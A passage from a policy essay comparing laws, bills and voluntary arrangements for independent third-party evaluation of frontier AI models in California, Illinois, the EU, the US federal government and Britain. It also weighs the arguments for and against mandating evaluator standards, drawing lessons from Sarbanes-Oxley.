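The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in this area, and Trahan's office lists Illinois' SB 315 among the laws it targets. California's two new laws might partly remain in force because they regulate auditors rather than developers. Illinois anticipated a federal law, so its act already lets companies comply by following federal rules if those rules include equivalent audits.

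### Fathom's case, and who backed the bills

Fathom argues that legislators can't write good technical tests for models that don't exist yet, and that companies may have changed how they train their models by the time an agency updates its rules. It therefore wants the government to set the goal and license several IVOs, private organizations that would compete to find the best way to measure progress toward it. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," Fathom wrote when it welcomed the FRONTIER Act. It also values the government's power to revoke a license when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field".

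*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner piece by a Fathom author, argues that people who want AI to move faster and people who want it to slow down both rely on what developers choose to tell them, so both should want better measurement. This is a good argument for having evaluators, but it doesn't settle whether they should compete for developers' business, and the evidence from Gujarat on that question is discouraging.

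Fathom has been unusually successful for a young nonprofit. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the group that proposed the bill. Virginia hasn't adopted an IVO system, but in April its governor signed two bills that direct a state commission to study one, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification* (2026). California's version kept Fathom's name for the verifiers, but it doesn't require anyone to use them, and they can't trigger an order against a model.

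AI companies have supported parts of this legislation. According to MultiState, OpenAI endorsed using the framework common to the California, New York and Illinois laws as a basis for a national standard, and called the approach "reverse federalism". Endorsing the common framework doesn't by itself show that OpenAI wanted Illinois' audits.

Anthropic's proposals have more in common with the FRONTIER Act, since Amodei's June plan also combined mandatory outside tests with a government power to block models. His November proposal goes further than the bill in one respect, because it would write embedded evaluators into federal law. Under the bill, an IVO would have access on request but would not be based inside the company.

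### Europe's code and the Commission's experts

The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

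The requirement to hire an outside evaluator comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, not from the Act. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

Companies that signed must have independent external evaluators examine a model before release, in addition to doing their own tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good security, and must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management. California's SB 813 uses very similar wording but omits financial independence. A company that signed chooses its own evaluators, and can go without them if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.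 The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company might also fail to find anyone because it offered only four days and a restrictive contract.

The code gives evaluators more access and protection once a model is on the market. Companies must give "an adequate number" of them free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's chain of thought. Companies also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. A company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

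This promise closely resembles the legal and technical safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and none of the American texts has anything like it. But it protects people who test released models, so an embedded evaluator who studies training records at OpenAI would still depend mainly on the contract. It covers lawsuits and closed accounts, but a company could still leave an evaluator off next year's list.

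Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, regardless of the company's choice of evaluator. It can do this if the company's information isn't enough to judge compliance or if the model may pose a systemic risk. The experts must be independent of every AI provider. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

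Unlike METR and Apollo, Commission experts have a legal right of access and don't need the company to invite them back. They still need the Commission's approval, and the Act doesn't entitle the public to see their findings. The power is meant for specific investigations, so these experts can't replace people who follow a company's work from month to month.

### The White House Accord

In August, the White House met with the leading AI companies and produced a voluntary framework for government review of their models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House kept the details from the public, which annoyed smaller AI companies.

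The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, give a board committee responsibility for them, and work with an external auditor or evaluator, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

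As reported, the accord sets no test of independence and no minimum level of access for auditors. It doesn't specify whether the public will see an auditor's findings, whether a company needs more than one auditor, or what happens to an auditor who reports embarrassing findings. A company could comply with a serious embedded evaluation or with a two-week review by a friendly consulting firm. OpenAI has already said that its four November assessments support its commitments under the accord, and no one has the authority to overrule that claim.

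The accord may still be useful, because having no evaluator at all is more embarrassing for a company that has publicly signed it. The administration may also be moving toward firmer rules. In October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

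### Governments as evaluators

A government can also test models itself. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to their models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's AI Safety Institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

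These institutes avoid most of the conflicts described so far. Taxpayers fund them, so their staff don't depend on contracts from companies. They can also work with classified information about weapons that no private evaluator should have. But Britain's institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, and it learned in 2026 that someone other than the company can also refuse access.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities considered them secure. As a result, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The British institute had apparently done nothing to provoke the loss of access.

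The administration reversed its position in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on October 11, and Narayan announced the next day that Britain would keep its early access. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about whether any such arrangement is permanent, in a report carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

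The British institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg, and it still lost access because of a decision in another country. A contract with Anthropic would probably not have helped, since Anthropic was following its own government's request. This is a practical reason to use both public and private evaluators. METR could have kept working at Anthropic while the British institute was shut out, and a government institute could keep testing if METR's donors lost interest.

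### The texts against the letter's five conditions

The American laws and the federal bill are strongest on independence, where they mostly copy rules from auditing. None of them requires a company to use several evaluators on the same question or protects an evaluator from losing work after a harsh report.

| Instrument | Independence | Differing viewpoints | Transparency | Protection from retaliation | Access |
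|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | No control by the company; no pay tied to results | Not required | IVOs report on their methods and funding, not on companies | None | No right to access |
| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Bars serious conflicts, job talks during an audit and some recent employees | Not required | Report goes only to the company | Only for auditors' staff who report their own employer | No right to access, but auditors must report gaps |
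| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No financial interest on either side; no pay tied to results | One auditor is enough | Redacted report within 30 days | None for auditors | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| EU Code of Practice (signed in 2025) | No financial, operational or management dependence | Several evaluators after release | Companies can't normally delay findings on released models beyond 30 business days | No lawsuits or account bans over responsible tests of released models | Includes released models with the fewest safeguards |
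| EU Commission experts (enforcement since August 2026) | Independent of all AI providers; the Commission chooses | Left to the Commission | No public report guaranteed | The company can't dismiss them | API, source code or other means, backed by fines |
| FRONTIER Act IVOs (bill) | Licensed as independent of the AI industry | One IVO is enough | Redacted public report; the government can see everything | Immunity from some lawsuits, but not from replacement | Records, systems and staff on request |
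| White House Accord (voluntary) | No reported definition | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

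## What are the arguments against mandating standards?

Almost nobody in this debate opposes outside evaluation itself. In an August letter opposing California's SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, said it supported "strong, risk-based AI governance." The bill didn't require any company to hire an evaluator, but the group still objected to the state deciding which evaluators are qualified.

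That is an objection to having an official standard at all. Other critics would accept a standard but oppose a law that makes companies meet it. Making the standard voluntary would address their objection, but it wouldn't fix the flaws in a bad standard.

### Is the science ready for a standard?

Rules written now may require everyone to use evaluation methods that will soon look foolish, and opponents of standards can quote evaluators to support this argument. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR, in a report carried by WFAE, that more sources of variation affect the result as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents. "It's a mess," she said. The Business Software Alliance worried that a state designation would favor particular benchmarks before anyone knew which ones worked. NTIA recorded the view of Databricks, a data and AI company, that the field was "not mature enough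 to support mandatory third-party audits".

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) takes a milder position on behalf of the leading developers. It describes outside assessment as useful "in appropriate contexts" to complement a company's own work, not replace it. An assessor can check the company's tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for example on classified subjects. The Forum thinks outside assessment helps most when a model is close to a dangerous level of ability, and that a narrower check may be enough for a model far below it. It adds that few organizations can do the work and that, without common technical standards, their results are hard to compare.

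It would be wasteful to send a large team to study every minor model. But under the Forum's approach, the developer decides when outside checking is appropriate, and a company that wrongly believes its model is harmless will also believe the model needs little of it.

The best reply to the immaturity objection is that the Minimum Conditions letter and AEF-1 mostly don't prescribe tests. It doesn't take a mature science of evaluation to establish whether an evaluator owns shares in the company, had four days or 20 to do the work, or could publish its conclusions. These conditions arguably matter more while the science is weak, because readers have to rely more on the evaluator's judgment.

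This reply doesn't work for rules about results. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would have to decide whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which no one can do reliably with current methods. The competition among verifiers that Fathom favors might improve the methods over time, but verifiers would still have to sign judgments in the meantime.

In 2024, Anthropic expected some testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wrote that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). By June 2026 it wanted mandatory testing because Amodei thought the risks had arrived, though he didn't claim that evaluators had worked out how to measure them.

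### Who would benefit from a credential?

People who write a standard may write one that they can meet and their competitors can't. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the California bill, gives this worry some support. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. Three consumer and civil-society groups said it wasn't clear that anyone in the country could qualify, except perhaps Fathom.

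The AI Evaluator Forum has a similar problem. Its members wrote AEF-1, and several would compete for evaluation work if a law adopted the standard. When Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute devoted to AI verification, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases, a skeptic could reply that people who work in evaluation would naturally favor a law that requires evaluations.

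One reply is to let many kinds of organizations apply and to watch for barriers. SB 813 lets universities and individuals apply, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) study the market for verifiers every year. Legislators can also keep the profession from controlling its own rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a five-member board to oversee auditors of listed companies and allows exactly two members to be accountants. An AI standards body could similarly include evaluators without giving them a majority.

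It is hard to make a credential both demanding and open to new evaluators. The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 813 didn't require applicants to show a minimum level of experience or a record of comparable work. Requiring both would keep out some weak evaluators but also most new ones. It would presumably benefit EY, a member of the Alliance and one of the world's largest audit firms.

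### False confidence and borrowed blame

Consumer groups, by contrast, objected that the first version of SB 813 would protect AI developers too much. It would have let private organizations certify AI systems, and developers of certified systems could then have defeated lawsuits over injuries and property damage unless they had caused the harm intentionally. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity gave the example of a certified AI drone that accidentally shot down a passenger plane. The developer would not have been liable, even if the certifier was already losing its designation for poor work.

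The committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for clients would have reason to lower their standards. The staff also thought a company with immunity would have little reason to keep looking for new dangers after it got its certificate.

Legislators fixed the worst of this problem. They first weakened the immunity to a presumption that a plaintiff could rebut, and the final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance then worried that if courts consider audits, a company without one may look careless, so a voluntary audit could become a "de facto expectation". Both sides may be overestimating the clause's effect, because courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out.

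Certification can create false confidence even without a liability shield. TÜV Rheinland, one of the German inspection companies that grew out of the boiler associations, certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP for more than a decade. In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job had been to check the company's quality system rather than test the implants, a distinction few patients would have known.

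An AI company could benefit from the same confusion if its auditor checked only whether it followed its own safety framework, as Illinois will require. The best remedy is for evaluators to publish what they tested, what they couldn't test and how sure they are, instead of awarding a pass. METR mostly works this way already. But if a law requires a yes-or-no verdict, evaluators will give one, and the company will publicize it.

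Some critics also fear that private audits will replace stronger regulation. The three California groups preferred that legislators regulate AI like other dangerous products instead. Rep. Josh Gottheimer wants the government itself to review the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator newsletter Amuse on X. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group had already called the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act too weak. These critics have a point about substitution, but they are arguing for additional government powers, and government reviewers would benefit from independent reports too.

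### Are there enough evaluators to require them?

The remaining objections are to making standards mandatory. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". If a law makes every large developer hire an auditor by the same date, the few good evaluators will be overbooked, and companies will have to hire whoever is left. Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse. NTIA noted that demand for people who are both qualified and fully independent could exceed supply, at least in the short term.

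Skilled evaluators are scarce, but few companies would need audits. Suppose a law covers six developers, and each annual audit takes ten skilled people half a year. That is 30 person-years of work annually. METR has fewer than 50 staff, so it couldn't do this alone without dropping most of its research. Several organizations together could probably manage it by 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, especially if Accenture spends what it has promised.

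The trade groups wrote in their letter that auditors needed professional standards, oversight and consequences for misconduct, but the Assembly committee took this to mean that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework. AB 1405 supplies part of that framework. Anthropic's June proposal would also pair a mandate with government or pooled funding and support for new evaluators.

There is some evidence from accounting that strict rules can raise quality by driving out weaker auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. These firms had been worse than average, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a company might fail. But AI evaluation is a much smaller field, so losing even two or three good evaluators would matter.

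### Licenses as a lever

A government that licenses evaluators can also punish them. Mats Järlström, who had a degree in electrical engineering, criticized the timing of Oregon's traffic lights. In 2017, the state's engineering board fined him $500 for calling himself an engineer and doing engineering calculations without a license. He sued, and a federal court later ruled in his favor.

An administration could treat an AI evaluator similarly if it embarrassed a favored company, or could license only evaluators that shared its politics. It could also use evaluators' reports to decide who may build AI. The White House already made Anthropic temporarily shut out Britain's AI institute in 2026, so it is reasonable to worry that an official might misuse this power.

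Free-market writers make a milder version of the argument. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary certification in the 2025 bill but warned lawmakers against deciding too early who can certify that a company is acting in good faith.

A law can reduce the danger by requiring a license only for work that fulfills a legal duty. An unlicensed professor or a group like METR could then publish any criticism, but a company couldn't use their reports as its required audit. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 came close to this by defining an AI auditor as someone who audits on behalf of a third party. Every licensing law should say that people who test or criticize AI on their own behalf don't need permission. Written reasons for the decision and a right to appeal would also help an evaluator that lost its license.

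These safeguards wouldn't entirely remove the government's leverage, because an evaluator whose income came from licensed audits would still want to keep officials happy. But AI companies have similar leverage today, since they can refuse METR access without giving reasons or allowing an appeal.

### Costs for smaller developers

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so they may welcome rules that burden their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the Assembly committee, and Amuse on X reports that OpenAI's lobbyists have backed regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. The newsletter compares the possible result to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A new developer might run out of money during a wait that a rich one could afford.

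The bills deal with the direct cost by exempting nearly all developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years before it needs even a compliance audit. If audits cost $5 million a year, they would add $15 million, or 1.5%, to that minimum. Small developers could still be affected indirectly, for example if a customer starts asking every supplier for an audit because the big suppliers have one. The newsletter also concedes that a startup wouldn't face the licensing system on its first day, and its main concern is the shortage of verifiers.

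Trade groups' complaint about different rules in different states is stronger. TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face incompatible definitions of best practice. A single federal law could prevent this, but the FRONTIER Act may not provide one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Rep. Trahan's revised outline of November 19 would let states keep stricter laws. Trahan had not released the full text.

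The same article cites a Computer & Communications Industry Association estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws in general, so it isn't evidence about the cost of evaluators.

### Voluntary arrangements are faster

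Amodei published his essay in September 2026, and METR's staff were working inside Anthropic the following month. Illinois passed its law unusually quickly, but its first audits are still more than a year away. Congress is slower. In September, Rep. Obernolte called lawmaking a "frustratingly slow process" (quoted in Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December, but by late November the sponsors were instead rewriting the bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

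Opponents of mandates can reasonably add that a law might cut short companies' experiments with different terms. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying quite different arrangements, and after a year or two people will know much more about which terms work. A law could also turn today's minimum into the most that any company offers.

But the voluntary deals have moved faster partly because the companies could leave out what they disliked. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but by November Transluce had said publicly that it didn't have it. Conditions outside the embedded projects don't seem to be improving quickly either. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, and he expected this to get worse. Kokotajlo concludes that only a legal mandate, including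 rules on how extensive evaluations must be, would change the balance of power.

A company can also end a voluntary arrangement as quickly as it began one. The companies are probably at their most generous now, because they are under intense scrutiny after the summer's incidents. A law matters more when that scrutiny has faded.

### What happened after Sarbanes-Oxley

Both sides can learn from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Its most disputed part, Section 404, makes managers of listed companies assess the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate. Larger companies must also have their auditor give an opinion on those controls.

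Opponents of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's internal-control rules were right that compliance would cost more than the government expected. In 2003, the SEC estimated about $91,000 a year per company, not counting the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, then surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including that fee. Those companies had average revenue of about $5 billion, so the cost was under 0.1% of revenue. After regulators simplified the rules in 2007, the average cost for companies that needed an auditor's opinion on their controls fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, according to an SEC survey.

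The burden was much heavier for small companies. GAO reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of the $75 million threshold at which Section 404 first applied, and found that the rule led companies to report their earnings more cautiously but, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

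Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's opinion in 2010. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because some of them failed to disclose and fix weak controls. If that is right, some of these companies would have been better off paying for the audit.

The effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on audit quality is harder to determine. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and found that financial reporting had probably improved, but other reforms took effect at about the same time, so researchers can't attribute all of the improvement to the act. Many audits are still poor. In 2024, inspectors from the oversight board found that in 39% of the audits they examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors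 deliberately pick some risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

That number is a reason to doubt that a mandate would guarantee good evaluations, since auditors had been working under the act for more than 20 years. But the public only knows the number because the act also requires the oversight board to inspect auditors. Illinois's AI law doesn't provide for inspectors like these, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is a serious omission.

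Some people who commented to NTIA wanted to use the Sarbanes-Oxley definition of independence for AI, which seems feasible, but others warned that auditors can meet a formal definition and still be captured by whoever pays them. Accountants in 2002 also had decades of agreed accounting principles to audit against, and AI evaluators don't. The act's history therefore gives some reassurance about the cost of mandating standards, but not much about mandating them while the science is immature.

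### Between a mandate and nothing

Lawmakers have at least five options short of compulsory audits. One is SB 813, which the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls a "voluntary flexible framework".

The simplest alternative to mandating standards is to make companies disclose the terms of their evaluations. For each major model, a company would publish who tested it, for how long, with what access, who paid, what the company redacted and which requests it refused. A company that used no outside evaluator would have to say so. NTIA thought transparency about an audit's methods and goals might be the most important check on quality. SecureBio's four days with Astra became public because SecureBio chose to disclose them. Under this rule, readers could compare those four days with the time every other evaluator got. But a company that didn't care about its reputation could disclose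 terrible terms and keep them.

Under comply-or-explain, a company follows a standard or publicly explains why it didn't. British listed companies have followed governance codes this way since the 1990s. This approach suits a young science because a company with a better method can use that method and give its reasons. OpenAI, for example, would have had to explain why Transluce couldn't use Slack. But the explanations can be empty, and Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) found that British companies often gave a standard phrase or no reason at all. Shareholders in those companies can vote against the directors, but most people affected by an AI model have no vote at the company that made it.

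Buyers and insurers could also require the standard. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that companies might seek certification just to gain the trust of government procurement officers and others. Governments buy a lot of AI, so a purchasing rule could strongly influence companies. But it wouldn't cover a model that the company doesn't sell, and about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. It would also give officials some of the same leverage as a license.

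Insurers have a good reason to want honest evaluators, because they must pay claims if an evaluator is wrong. This incentive worked for steam boilers, which exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and the worst ones would cost far more than any insurer could pay.

Finally, a law could protect evaluators without licensing them, by requiring safe harbors for good-faith research and protecting employees who talk to evaluators. This option avoids most of the objections to mandates because nobody would need a credential, but companies could still refuse to give any evaluator access.

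| Option | Objections it answers well | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluation terms | Immature science, too few evaluators, incumbents, licensing, most of the cost | False confidence among people who don't read the disclosures |
| Comply-or-explain | Immature science, too few evaluators, most of the cost | Incumbents may write the standard; empty explanations can create false confidence |
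| Procurement rules | Slow lawmaking, since agencies can often change purchasing terms themselves | Costs for small suppliers, government leverage, too few evaluators |
| Insurance requirements | Government leverage, and some of the false confidence, since the insurer loses money if it is wrong | Immature science, costs for small developers |
| Protection without licensing | Too few evaluators, incumbents, licensing, costs | Immature science; some companies may complain about bad-faith researchers |

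Disclosure requirements and protection from retaliation work well together, and a legislature could enact both in a short law without deciding how models should be tested. However, a company could comply with both and still refuse to give an evaluator access, and only a mandate would change that.
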